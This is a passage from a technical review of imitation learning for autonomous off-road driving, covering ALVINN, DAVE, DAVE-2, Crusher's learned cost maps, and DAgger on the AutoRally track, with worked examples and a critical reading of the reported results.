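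Pomerleau added a second set of 960 output units and trained the network to reproduce its input image there while it also produced the steering direction. When the network drives, the program compares the real image *I* with the rebuilt image *R* by their correlation

$$\rho(I,R)=\frac{\overline{IR}-\bar I\,\bar R}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R}$$

A bar means the average over all pixels, and σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. Correlation does not depend on overall brightness or contrast, which can change even on a familiar road.

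For example, a row of four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 could represent a bright road between dark verges. If the network rebuilds the row as 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, the error is zero because the pattern is the same, even though the contrast is lower. If it rebuilds the row as 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, the road is half as wide and the error rises to 0.42.

Pomerleau tested the idea by running a network trained on single-lane roads over a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single lane, forked and became a two-lane street. The reconstruction error rose and fell with the steering error, measured against a person's steering, with a correlation of 0.92. The driving system slowed down when the reconstruction error was high. It also ran several networks in parallel and let the one with the lowest reconstruction error steer. In this way the van drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to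 30 miles per hour. A sharp rise in reconstruction error where a rough map showed a junction confirmed that the van had reached it.

The 0.92 correlation between reconstruction error and steering error comes from one short stretch of road, where the network steered badly on the unfamiliar parts. Off the road, the network may rebuild a patch of flowers badly even though the flowers are harmless. It may also miss a rock hidden in grass, because the grass looks like all the other grass and is rebuilt well. Pomerleau attributes the method's success to the few hidden units and the narrow range of training situations. A larger network might rebuild an unfamiliar image so well that the error would not reveal it, which is one reason modern detectors of unfamiliar input often work differently. Pomerleau also warned that rebuilding the image forces the hidden units to encode irrelevant features, though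 his tests had shown no loss of steering accuracy.

### The DAVE truck and its driver

DAVE stands for DARPA Autonomous Vehicle, after the US defence research agency that paid for it. The project ran from September 2003 to June 2004 and involved the company Net-Scale Technologies and Yann LeCun of New York University (NYU). *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, by LeCun, Muller and colleagues, describes a tenth-scale four-wheel-drive truck about 50 centimetres long, with two colour cameras mounted 11 centimetres apart. The truck was cheap enough to risk crashing but too small to carry a powerful computer, so a radio link sent the video to a PC, which returned steering and throttle commands about ten times a second. At its usual speed of 2 metres per second, the truck moved about 20 centimetres between commands.

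The task was to drive straight ahead over unfamiliar ground and steer around obstacles. The operator wore video goggles showing the view from one of the cameras and steered with a joystick. Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), the project's final report, sets out the rules for driving. The operator was to go straight whenever no obstacle was in sight, and to begin every turn at about the same distance from an obstacle and turn by about the same amount each time. Some runs had to contain no obstacles and no turns. The team recorded in parks, playgrounds, gardens and building sites, in different weather and at different times of day. Someone later cut out by hand any stretch where the operator had to turn only to get the truck into position.

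These rules kept the recordings from pairing similar images with different commands, except that they didn't specify which side to pass an obstacle on, so the data could still contain left and right turns in front of similar trees. The distance rule probably also left gaps in the recordings. If the operator always turns two metres before a tree, the recordings contain few images of a tree one metre dead ahead, which is what the cameras capture when the network turns late. ALVINN's shifted images were meant to fill such gaps, but the DAVE team used nothing comparable.

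The network had six layers and was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small sets of weights across the whole image, so it could detect a learned feature wherever it appeared. Its input was a brightness channel and two colour channels from each camera, at 149 by 58 pixels. Four of the six feature maps in the first layer combined both cameras' images, so they could learn to compare the two views and estimate distance. Later layers reduced the maps to 100 numbers, from which the network computed two outputs, one for steering left and one for steering right. The network had about 3.15 million connections but only 72,000 adjustable parameters, because many connections shared the same weight.

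LeCun and colleagues gave DAVE's network one pair of images at a time so that it would not learn to repeat the last command. They expected that a network trained on several successive frames would pick up how fast the truck was already turning and drive in circles. Using a single pair meant losing the information about motion that successive frames contain.

### A test error of 35.8 per cent

The final data set held about 1,500 clips with 127,000 pairs of frames. The team trained on 95,000 pairs and tested on 32,000 from different clips, often recorded in different places. About 5 per cent of the frames had interference or dropouts from the radio link, and the team left them in to train the network under realistic conditions.

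An earlier set of about 225,000 frames was larger but worse. Net-Scale Technologies trained the same network on each set and sorted the steering into left, straight and right. The network classified 42 per cent of test frames correctly when trained on the old data and 64 per cent when trained on the new. Between the two sets, the radio link had become more reliable, the truck had stopped breaking down and the operator had become more skilled, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. The network trained on the old data also seems to have been tested on old frames, in which case some of the gain reflects cleaner test images.

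After training, the network disagreed with the operator on 35.8 per cent of test frames and 25.1 per cent of training frames. LeCun and colleagues stress that these figures are not collision rates, because the network can disagree with the operator and still steer safely. It might pass a tree on the left where the operator passed it on the right. If it turns slightly earlier than the operator, every frame counts as an error until the operator turns too. Two nearly equal angles also count as a disagreement if they fall on either side of the line between "left" and "straight". They plotted the network's steering beside the operator's for 8,000 test frames and judged from the plot that the truck would have hit very few obstacles. But the test was open-loop, so it included none of the views that the truck's own mistakes would have produced.

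The final report contains another sign that the test score was a poor measure of behaviour. When the team fed the network one camera's image twice, which removed all depth information from stereo vision, the share of correct test frames fell only from 64.2 to 62.8 per cent. Yet by placing objects in front of the truck indoors, they could create situations in which the two-camera network avoided the obstacle and the one-camera network failed. Such situations were either rare in the test data or had little effect on the average.

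### How DAVE drove

LeCun and colleagues call actual runs the best measure of performance, but they offer videos of typical runs instead of a count of successes. According to the final report, the truck drove through tight gaps between obstacles, including one manoeuvre that a human driver couldn't repeat after several tries. NYU's project page lists clips in which the truck drives through cluttered backyards, squeezes between a trailer and another obstacle, and avoids people's moving legs. In one clip the low sun upsets the steering, and the truck avoids the obstacle only once the obstacle hides the sun. When the truck drove towards the sun, the cameras' automatic exposure darkened the whole picture, which made obstacles hard to see.

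Twelve years later, in the NVIDIA paper *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) put DAVE's mean distance between crashes at about 20 metres in complex environments. They concluded that DAVE was not reliable enough to replace modular systems, which divide driving into separate steps such as detecting obstacles and planning a path. Two of them, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, had worked on DAVE. The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind the figure or define a complex environment.

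DAVE's truck crashed every 20 metres on average, which at 2 metres per second is ten seconds of driving, or about 100 commands. If crashes came at a constant average rate, the truck would cross its 50-metre-wide training ground without a crash in about 8 per cent of attempts. This is compatible with the impressive videos, because a truck that meets an obstacle every 2 metres would crash this often even if it avoided nine out of ten. The project helped persuade DARPA, its sponsor, to launch LAGR (Learning Applied to Ground Robots), a larger programme that began in December 2004.

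### Corrections that taught the truck to go straight

In January 2004 the team let the trained network drive the truck and recorded a supervisor's corrections. The supervisor placed the truck in front of obstacles and took over only when it was clearly heading for one. This method resembles DAgger, although the team called it reinforcement learning in the final report. In three days they collected 349 clips with about 24,000 frames. They also fitted the truck with sonar, tilt sensors and a compass, and trained the new network to predict the readings of these sensors as well as the supervisor's steering.

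The resulting network drove straight ahead and almost never tried to avoid anything. Net-Scale Technologies attributes this to how the data recorded the supervisor's steering. The supervisor mostly left the truck alone and steered only to correct the network's mistakes, so most frames taught the network to go straight. An untouched joystick was presumably recorded as "straight ahead" even while the network was correctly steering around a tree. DAgger avoids this problem because the expert gives the right command for every situation, including those the learner handles well.

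In a second attempt, the team gave weight only to the frames in which the supervisor had intervened and the sensor data had arrived intact. The truck drove better than in the first attempt but still worse than with ordinary cloning. Hardware faults had spoiled some of the new data. The sensor signals dropped out beyond about 50 metres or behind a building, and the camera lenses had scratched the truck's plastic windscreen, which left a blurred spot in the centre of the images. By the time the team had fixed the windscreen and the antennas, snow prevented them from recording again. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether corrections help when the data are recorded properly.

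### DAVE-2 and offset cameras

NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steered a full-sized car on public roads. Bojarski and colleagues recorded about 72 hours of driving and trained a nine-layer network with about 250,000 parameters. They say that recordings of good driving are not enough, because without examples of recovery the car slowly drifts off the road.

To correct this, the team mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. When the human driver was in the centre of the lane, the left camera recorded the view a central camera would have if the car were too far to the left. The team paired that image with a command to steer back to the right, and paired the right camera's image with a command to steer back to the left. After training, the car drove with the central camera alone.

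To simulate positions between the cameras and all changes of heading, the team altered the image from the nearest camera much as Pomerleau had. They treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles and trees, but they found that it did little harm to training on roads. They drew the sizes of the shifts and rotations from a bell-shaped distribution with twice the spread they had measured in human driving. They set the steering command for each altered image to bring the car back to the desired position and heading within two seconds.

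The team first tested the network in a simulator that altered recorded video to match where the network had steered. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The score assumes that each intervention takes six seconds, so ten of them in 600 seconds give 90 per cent autonomy. The simulator altered its images by the same flat-ground method as the training data, so only the road tests could reveal problems caused by the distortions. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another, and it covered 10 miles of a divided highway without an intervention.

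On rough ground, an offset camera has an advantage over an altered image because it records the correct shape of the rocks as seen from the offset position. But without a boom, the camera can't be offset by more than the vehicle's width, which limits the offset to about 20 centimetres on a truck the size of DAVE. It also tilts with the vehicle, so it never records the view from a robot whose wheels are on the stones next to the driver's path. The correction still assumes that the ground between the displaced position and the target is drivable.

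DAVE-2 drove on some unpaved roads, where its first layers clearly detected the outline of the road. When Bojarski and colleagues gave it an image of a forest with no road, the same layers produced mostly noise.

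## Crusher: learning terrain costs instead of commands

ALVINN and DAVE learned which way to steer from each image. Crusher was an unmanned vehicle built for cross-country routes over ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) instead fitted a cost map to the routes that experts chose, and a planner used the map to drive the vehicle. Researchers call this approach inverse reinforcement learning, or inverse optimal control, because it works backwards from good behaviour to the costs that would explain it.

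### Why the team did not copy commands

Silver and colleagues argue that a policy which predicts commands is purely reactive. It does not compute where a command will lead, so the current observation must contain everything relevant to the choice. They accept this limitation for simple tasks such as following a given path. But Crusher's waypoints were 200 to 1,000 metres apart, and its onboard sensors supplied costs only out to 60 metres. The better way round a thicket may depend on a ravine far beyond that range, and a planner can account for the ravine if it has a map made from satellite images.

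Planners need terrain costs, which engineers usually set by hand. A map that only separates obstacles from open ground is too crude for rough terrain, where a vehicle may have to decide how far to push through bushes to avoid a small ditch. People who drive well off-road are poor at stating such trade-offs as numbers. Over more than three years, Crusher's engineers spent hundreds of hours on the function that turned sensor data into costs, making 145 changes to its structure and saving more than 300 changes to its parameters.

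### Raising and lowering costs

Crusher's perception software describes each cell *x* of a grid by a list of features *F*<sub>x</sub>, such as the height of objects and the density of vegetation. A cost function *C* turns the features into a positive number, and the planner looks for the path with the lowest total. Training searches for a *C* under which the expert's path *P*<sub>e</sub> is the cheapest way from its start to its goal. It minimises

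$$\sum_{x\in P_e}C(F_x)-\min_{P}\sum_{x\in P}\big(C(F_x)-L(x)\big)$$

plus a penalty on complicated cost functions. *L*(*x*) is 0 on the expert's path and, in a simple version, 1 everywhere else. It makes all other routes look cheaper during training, so the expert's path has to win by a margin. Without a margin, a cost of zero everywhere would satisfy the requirement, since all paths would tie.

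The algorithm, LEARCH (short for "learning to search"), repeats a few steps:

1. Start with the same cost in every cell.
2. Plan a path from the expert's start to the expert's goal under the current costs, less the margin.
3. Count how often each path visits each kind of terrain. Visits that both paths make to the same kind of terrain cancel.
4. Fit a simple function *R* to the difference, positive where the planner went more often and negative where the expert did.
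5. Multiply each cost by e<sup>ηR</sup>, where η sets the size of the step, and return to step 2.

An invented grid of six cells shows the effect. The vehicle can move between cells that share an edge.

| Grass | Grass | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Start (bare soil) | Bush | Goal (bare soil) |

The expert drives round the bush over the three grass cells. Both routes include the start and the goal, so those cells cancel. *R* is +1 for bush and −1 for grass, and each step multiplies or divides a cost by 1.5.

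| Updates so far | Cost of bush | Cost of a grass cell | Route through the bush, less margin | Route over the grass | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | Bush |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2.00 | Bush |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 1.33 | Bush |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.30 | 2.38 | 0.89 | Grass |

After two updates, the grass route already has a lower real cost, 1.33 against 2.25, but the margin requires a third update. The two paths then match and the costs stop changing. Bushes elsewhere on the map now also have a cost of 3.38, because cost depends on terrain features rather than location.

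Some earlier systems had labelled all ground near the driver's path as bad. LEARCH raises costs only where the planner's route goes and the expert's doesn't. It lowers costs along the expert's route only until that route has the lowest total cost, so it doesn't treat all the ground the expert drove over as good.

The map built from onboard sensors changes as the vehicle moves, so the team split each demonstration into time steps. At each step, they compared the planner's route with the rest of the expert's path, counting only the cells that the sensors had observed by then. They also kept the raw sensor data, so they could recompute the features and relearn the costs without driving again when the perception software changed.

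### Demonstrations that no costs can explain

If the bush in the grid were replaced with grass and the expert still took the detour, no positive cost for grass would make the expert's three cells cheaper than the planner's one. Because the expert visits grass three times and the planner only once, every update would keep lowering the cost of grass, distorting what is learned about grass from the other demonstrations. Silver and colleagues call such a demonstration unachievable, and correct for it by giving the planner's visits and the expert's visits the same total weight. In the all-grass grid, the planner's single visit then counts +1 and the expert's three count −1/3 each, so the cost of grass does not change. In one of their examples, the cost of grass was about 12 per cent higher with this weighting than without it, and the planner could then reproduce a demonstration it had previously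 failed to match.

When a driver makes a smaller error and passes slightly too close to a tree, the algorithm cannot raise the cost of trees enough to explain the other demonstrations. To handle such errors, the team let the algorithm replace the expert's path with the lowest-cost path inside a narrow corridor around it. In their example with trees, this made the cost of trees three times as high on average. Wide corridors removed detail that the expert had intended, and the planned paths then matched held-out driving less well.

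Experts also change their minds, as when a driver heads straight on, discovers a dead end and turns away. Early in such a recording, the sensors show open ground ahead, yet the recorded path avoids it. To find these moments, the team fitted an unusually flexible cost function to a single demonstration and dropped the time steps that it still fitted much worse than the rest. Removing about 10 per cent of one demonstration this way slightly improved the match on held-out driving.

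*Robot navigation from human demonstration* (Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment, 2022) still describes the margin method as weak when demonstrations are imperfect or the features cannot describe what the driver did. It cites a 2008 version of the method, and the three remedies above answer part of the criticism. The paper's own method assigns every path a probability proportional to e raised to its total reward, so a slightly poor demonstration is less probable but does not break a constraint. The method needs few demonstrations, and an operator can correct the robot while it is working. But the reward has to be a weighted sum of the features, which may be too simple for some behaviour.

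### Field trials against hand-tuned costs

The team first used LEARCH on prior maps, which cover a whole site and come from satellite images and aerial laser scans. An expert drew example routes on the image. For a site of 2 square kilometres this took 12 minutes, while classifying the terrain and tuning the costs by hand took an hour. Routes planned with the learned costs were also closer to held-out expert routes than those planned with the hand-tuned costs, with a mismatch of 0.43 against 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

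Crusher then drove two courses, once with each kind of map. The onboard system, whose costs were still hand-tuned, scored the ground the vehicle crossed.

| Course and prior map | Distance (km) | Mean speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
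| 2, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no prior map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further, but the total cost was 23 per cent lower on one course and 15 per cent lower on the other. The improvement in average cost was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and that in speed only at the 10 per cent level. On the second course, the hand-tuned map led the vehicle over a worse spot than it met with no map, though one run is weak evidence. Crusher later used learned maps for more than 600 kilometres of driving monitored by the project's sponsor.

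Three operators drove Crusher by remote control for about 3 kilometres in total to provide training data for the onboard costs, a few hours' work spread over months. The team compared the hand-tuned cost function with three learned ones, running each on 295 legs between waypoints, more than 150 kilometres in all.

| Onboard cost function | Mean commanded speed (m/s) | Switches between forward and reverse, per metre | Safety stops per leg |
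|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Learned with the long-range planner | 3.34 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| Learned with the local planner, examples adapted first | 3.39 | 0.082 | 0.030 |

The long-range planner ignores Crusher's turning limits, whereas the local planner chooses from a small set of motions the vehicle can carry out. Costs high enough to steer the long-range planner round an obstacle were too low for the local planner, and the safety operator had to stop the vehicle twice as often. A learned cost function is therefore tuned to one planner. The most successful version first replaced each stretch of the expert's path with a similar motion that the local planner could produce. It drove faster than the hand-tuned system and reversed less.

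The evidence on safety is weaker than the 150 kilometres of driving might suggest. The rates correspond to about 8 stops for the hand-tuned system and 9 for the best learned one, or roughly one every 4 or 5 kilometres of progress. The difference is not statistically significant, but there were too few stops to rule out a considerable difference.

### What replanning fixes and what it leaves

If the vehicle in the six-cell grid skids into the bush, where the expert never drove, the planner searches again from there and finds a path to the goal in the next cell. Replanning limits compounding error without recovery data, provided the sensors can measure the ground, the costs are right and the vehicle can still move.

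The learned costs can still be wrong. Terrain unlike any in the demonstrations gets whatever cost the fitted function outputs for its features. Planning can make this worse because the planner favours low-cost ground, so it is more likely to route the robot through a hazard whose cost is too low. Perception errors have the same effect. If the software classifies a rock in the grass as grass, the rock gets the cost of grass, however well the expert drove.

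The map also can't reflect a preference that its features don't capture. When Silver and colleagues learned costs from five terrain classes instead of the full set of features, the mismatch with expert routes rose from 0.43 to 0.52, still better than hand-tuning at 0.56. Because the map assigns costs to places and not to movements, an expert can't use it to teach the robot to cross logs at a right angle or to prefer gentle curves.

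### Adding a geometric cost

Dashora, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid Imitative Planning with Geometric and Predictive Costs in Off-road Environments*, tackle unfamiliar terrain by adding a cost that involves no learning. The planner scores 200 candidate paths and picks the path τ with the lowest value of

$$J(\tau)=C_{\text{goal}}(\tau)+(1-\varphi)\,C_{\text{learned}}(\tau)+\varphi\sum_i C_{\text{map}}(\tau_i)$$

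*C*<sub>goal</sub> penalises paths that don't head for the goal. *C*<sub>learned</sub> is minus the logarithm of the probability that a network trained on collision-free driving assigns to the path. *C*<sub>map</sub> is based on a laser scan of the surroundings and is evaluated at each point τ<sub>i</sub> of the path. φ sets the balance between *C*<sub>learned</sub> and *C*<sub>map</sub>.

The two costs tend to be wrong about different things. A laser-based map treats tall grass as solid and often misses small obstacles. The learned cost handles both if they appeared in the recordings, but it can fail on something that didn't, such as a painted wall. Invented numbers for three paths that head equally well for the goal, with φ = 0.5, show how adding the two costs can correct the errors of each.

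| Path | Learned cost | Geometric cost | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through tall grass | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Into a painted wall | 0.5 | 10 | 5.25 |
| Over small rocks | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |

The robot would drive into the wall if it used only the learned cost, and over the rocks if it used only the geometric cost. Adding the two costs makes it choose the grass, but does not protect it from a hazard that both miss, such as a new kind of obstacle too small for the laser to detect.

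In a simulator, the hybrid reached its goals more often than the next-best method, by over 10 per cent in the training area and over 80 per cent in an unfamiliar one. Dashora and colleagues report success relative to a planner that had a rough obstacle map of the whole area. That planner succeeded in only 72 per cent of runs and sometimes overturned the robot on a hill or led it into a dead end.

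Dashora, Jung and colleagues later used the same kind of learned path cost, without the geometric term, to drive a passenger-size off-road vehicle (*Imitative Models for Passenger-Scale Autonomous Off-Road Driving*). A separate controller tracked the chosen path, and the safety driver at first had to intervene 5.56 times per 100 metres. The team added the recorded corrections to the training data and retrained the model. After one round the rate was 2.20, compared with 2.83 for a behavioural cloning model that always output a single average path. After three rounds it was 1.5, or one intervention every 67 metres. Scoring whole paths helped, but the model still needed training data from the vehicle's own mistakes.

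### Terrain preferences from five minutes of driving

*Learning Autonomy* (Nagariya, Filev and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that needs less human driving for training because it has very little to learn. The planner considers 21 arcs, one for each steering command, at a fixed speed of 1 metre per second. It projects each arc into the camera image and computes five numbers: the shares of the arc's points that fall on mud, rock, water and impassable ground, and how close the arc's end is to a given reference path. A small neural network takes the numbers for all 21 arcs and predicts which arc the driver would choose.

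This is technically a classifier that copies commands, not a learned cost map, but its input describes where each command leads. ALVINN's and DAVE's networks had to infer that from the image. About five minutes of driving gave 2,726 examples. The driver preferred mud to rock, rock to water and water to impassable ground, and the training examples contained only choices between terrains next to each other in that order. In seven test scenarios with new shapes and new combinations, such as rock against impassable ground, the planner always made the choice the driver would have made.

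All of this took place on flat ground in a simulator that supplied the correct terrain class of every pixel, so the tests excluded slopes, ledges and the perception errors a real camera would add. Nagariya and colleagues leave real-world tests to future work. Five minutes may be enough to learn to rank four known terrain types by preference, but the experiment does not test how much data a robot needs to recognise them.

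### Filling gaps in the map and allowing for doubt

A robot has to plan across ground that a bush or a crest hides from its sensors. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to fill such gaps and to learn costs by a procedure close to LEARCH, using about four hours of expert driving. Software builds a map from the whole recorded drive, including measurements taken later from closer up, and the network learns to predict that map from what the sensors had observed by a given point in the drive. On held-out parts of the main test site, learning to fill the gaps reduced the average distance measure between planned and expert paths from 1.77 to 1.39.

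For each cell, the network also outputs a range of possible costs and their probabilities. The planner can then use the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes. At a setting of 0.8, it averages the worst 20 per cent. Suppose one cell certainly costs 2, while another costs 1 with a probability of 90 per cent and 10 otherwise. The uncertain cell has the lower mean, 1.9, but its worst 20 per cent average 5.5, so a planner using this setting avoids it. Triest and colleagues raise the setting gradually when the vehicle is fast and lower it when it is slow, so that it can push through dense vegetation instead of stopping. The rule applies whatever the reason for the low speed, so it could also reduce caution in front of a real hazard.

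The team tested four versions on a full-size all-terrain vehicle, on a snowy course of 1.4 kilometres.

| Version | Interventions | Of these, collisions | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs, gaps not filled | 4 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Hand-designed cost formula, weights fitted to expert driving, gaps filled | 1 | 1 | 5.23 |
| Learned costs, gaps filled | 2 | 2 | 4.79 |
| The same, with caution about uncertain cells | 1 | 0 | 4.49 |

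The trail had traffic cones on it, which did not appear in the training data. With the learned costs alone, the planner drove through the cones, whereas the cautious version drove round them into the grass. The paper's abstract claims 80 per cent fewer navigation errors, which fits these numbers only if each collision is counted twice, as a collision and as an intervention. Interventions alone fell from 4 to 1, or 75 per cent. The course was so short that one unlucky encounter could change the ranking. The hand-designed formula also needed no more interventions than the best learned version, and it drove faster.

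TravSUITE's map extends only about 50 metres from the vehicle in each direction along the grid. For longer routes, *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) uses overhead maps, as Crusher did, but learns them from 1,130 kilometres of public GPS tracks. It treats driven ground as passable and all other ground as unknown, with weak penalties for steep slopes and sudden drops. On seven routes, a wheeled robot needed about 85 per cent fewer interventions with such a map than with its local planner alone. However, the tracks came from unknown vehicles, so they show only that some vehicle got through.

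## AutoRally: expert corrections on a high-speed dirt track

AutoRally is a one-fifth-scale off-road car at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Imitation Learning for Agile Autonomous Driving* (2017; journal version 2020), Pan, Cheng and colleagues trained a network to drive it fast around a dirt track from camera images and wheel speeds. Like ALVINN and DAVE, the network copies commands, but much of its training data came from drives in which it shared control of the car while an expert supplied the right command for every situation the car got into.

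The main expert was a model-predictive controller, a program that repeatedly plans a short way ahead, and it had much better sensors than the network. The experiment is therefore good evidence that corrections can stop errors from compounding, but weaker evidence that a human operator can supply them.

### The car and its demonstrator

The car weighs 22 kilograms and is a metre long. The track is an oval about 3 metres wide and 30 metres long, lined with soft plastic tubes. Its surface changed from one experiment to the next, and crashes shifted the tubes. The task was to drive for one minute at a target speed of 7.5 metres per second, which took 3,000 commands at 50 a second.

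At every step, the controller searched for the best sequence of commands for the next two seconds, carried out the first command and then searched again. Its cost function penalised distance from the middle of the track, deviation from the target speed, sideways slip and large commands. The controller needed accurate satellite positioning and inertial sensors to locate the car. Pan, Cheng and colleagues report in *Learning Deep Neural Network Control Policies for Agile Off-Road Autonomous Driving* that these sensors cost more than 6,000 dollars, while the camera and wheel sensors that the network used cost less than 500. Human driving influenced the controller only indirectly, through ten minutes of recordings that helped to build its model of how the car moves.

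A person doing the same task by remote control averaged 5.09 metres per second, while the controller averaged 6.05. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to the delay in the radio link and to the person having poorer information about the car.

The network has about 10 million parameters. It takes one colour image of 160 by 80 pixels and the wheel speeds, and outputs steering and throttle. Training minimised the absolute error instead of the squared error to reduce the influence of a few odd labels.

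### How DAgger works

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to train a policy on the situations that it reaches itself.

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns from the recording.
2. The policy drives, alone or sharing control with the expert.
3. For every situation the vehicle reaches, the expert gives the command it would have chosen, whether or not the vehicle carries it out.
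4. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

Suppose the policy takes a left-hand bend too wide and drifts towards the outer tubes. The expert never drives there, so its recordings contain no such view. In DAgger, the drift produces the missing example, an image of the tubes close ahead labelled "hard left". Pomerleau's program had to construct such images and assume flat ground, whereas DAgger records real ones with the correct shapes and tilt. However, the vehicle has to go dangerously off course to record them.

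Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human expert in a kart-racing game, on a track that floats in space. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps of data, because most of the laps were alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after 15. The game put the kart back on the track after every fall, which doesn't happen with a real vehicle.

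In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned player often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position missing from the expert's recordings. DAgger's later rounds included that position, and the player learned to get free.

### What the guarantee requires

For plain cloning, the worst-case extra cost grows as *T*²ε. To see how DAgger improves on this, let π<sub>i</sub> be the policy that drives in round *i*, and let ℓ<sub>i</sub>(π) be the error that policy π would make in the situations reached in that round. If the expert takes no part in the driving, then

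$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\le\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N$$

The left side is the average error of the *N* policies, each measured on its own drive before training on that drive. The minimum on the right, ε<sub>N</sub>, is the error of the best single policy for all *N* drives, chosen with hindsight. The remainder, γ<sub>N</sub>, is the *regret*, which shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue if the loss function has a suitable shape.

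In a made-up example with three rounds, the policies have errors of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06 on their own drives, an average of 0.16. If the best single policy in hindsight has an error of 0.05, the regret is the difference, 0.11. At least one of the three policies must match or beat the average, so its error is 0.16 or less when it is driving.

Ross and colleagues combine this result with their bound of *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong command can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. The best policy's extra cost is then at most *uT*ε<sub>N</sub> plus a constant, so it grows at most linearly with *T* as long as *u* stays small.

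That bound counts a command as simply right or wrong, which suits steering badly. Pan and colleagues derive a version for continuous commands:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le C\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|a_t-a_t^*\|$$

Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is the learner's command, *a*<sub>t</sub>\* is the expert's, and the average is over situations the learner reaches. *C* measures how steeply the total cost rises with the size of one wrong command if the *expert* drives afterwards. An expert is called admissible if *C* does not grow with the length of the run, *T*. The matching bound for plain cloning contains a constant that measures the same rise if the *learner* drives afterwards. In the worst case that constant grows in proportion to *T*, so the bound again grows quadratically.

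These results depend on several conditions:

- The expert must give good commands even in situations it would never have entered.
- It must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes, which rules out a robot that has gone over a ledge.
- One policy must be able to fit all the labels. That fails if the expert reacts to something the learner's sensors don't show.
- The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as much as some parabola. The training loss of a deep network does not have this shape.
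- The number of rounds must be roughly in proportion to *uT*.

The AutoRally track met the recovery condition better than most off-road sites would, because it was level enough for fast driving and had soft edges. But with *T* = 3,000, the theory may require thousands of rounds, and Pan and colleagues ran only three. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to this car, and the case for the method rests on the test drives.

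### Cloning and corrections on the track

The controller first drove for one minute, which gave 3,000 frames. Three rounds of DAgger each added about another minute, bringing the total to about four minutes. At every step in these rounds, the car carried out either the controller's command or the network's, chosen at random. The probability of using the controller's command was 60 per cent in the first round, 36 in the second and about 21 in the third. For comparison, Pan and colleagues trained other networks by plain cloning on equal amounts of data from the controller alone.

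Each policy then had three attempts at driving for a minute on its own. The errors in the table measure how far each policy's commands were from the controller's.

| Driver or training method | Frames | Mean speed (m/s) | Share of the minute completed | Steering error | Throttle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | – | 6.05 | 100% | – | – |
| Human driver | – | 5.09 | 100% | – | – |
| Cloning | 3,000 | 4.97 | 100% | 0.092 | 0.124 |
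| Cloning | 6,000 | 6.02 | 51% | 0.162 | 0.055 |
| Cloning | 9,000 | 5.79 | 53% | 0.193 | 0.071 |
| Cloning | 12,000 | 5.95 | 69% | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| DAgger, one round | 6,000 | 6.02 | 100% | 0.112 | 0.067 |
| DAgger, two rounds | 9,000 | 5.89 | 100% | 0.095 | 0.055 |
| DAgger, three rounds | 12,000 | 6.07 | 100% | 0.073 | 0.055 |

The fairest comparison is at 6,000 frames, where both networks averaged 6.02 metres per second. The cloned network lasted about half a minute on average, and the DAgger network completed every run. In the crash Pan and colleagues illustrate, a cloned network hit the lower-left boundary, in an area the controller had rarely entered while demonstrating.

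The cloned network with the least data also completed every run, but it drove more than a metre per second slower. It had learned to steer fairly well but to use the throttle badly, and its low speed kept it from crashing, which the completion rate alone would not show. Cloned networks trained on more data copied the throttle better but the steering worse, so they drove faster and crashed.

Pan and colleagues measure runs in time instead of laps. If the oval is 30 metres from end to end, a minute at 6 metres per second is roughly four to six laps. Three completed runs out of three are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true success rate as low as 29 per cent. All nine runs with DAgger networks succeeded, and if the three networks are treated as one, that limit rises to 66 per cent. The paper reports one training session for each row, so chance differences between sessions could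 also explain part of the gap.

### What the networks responded to

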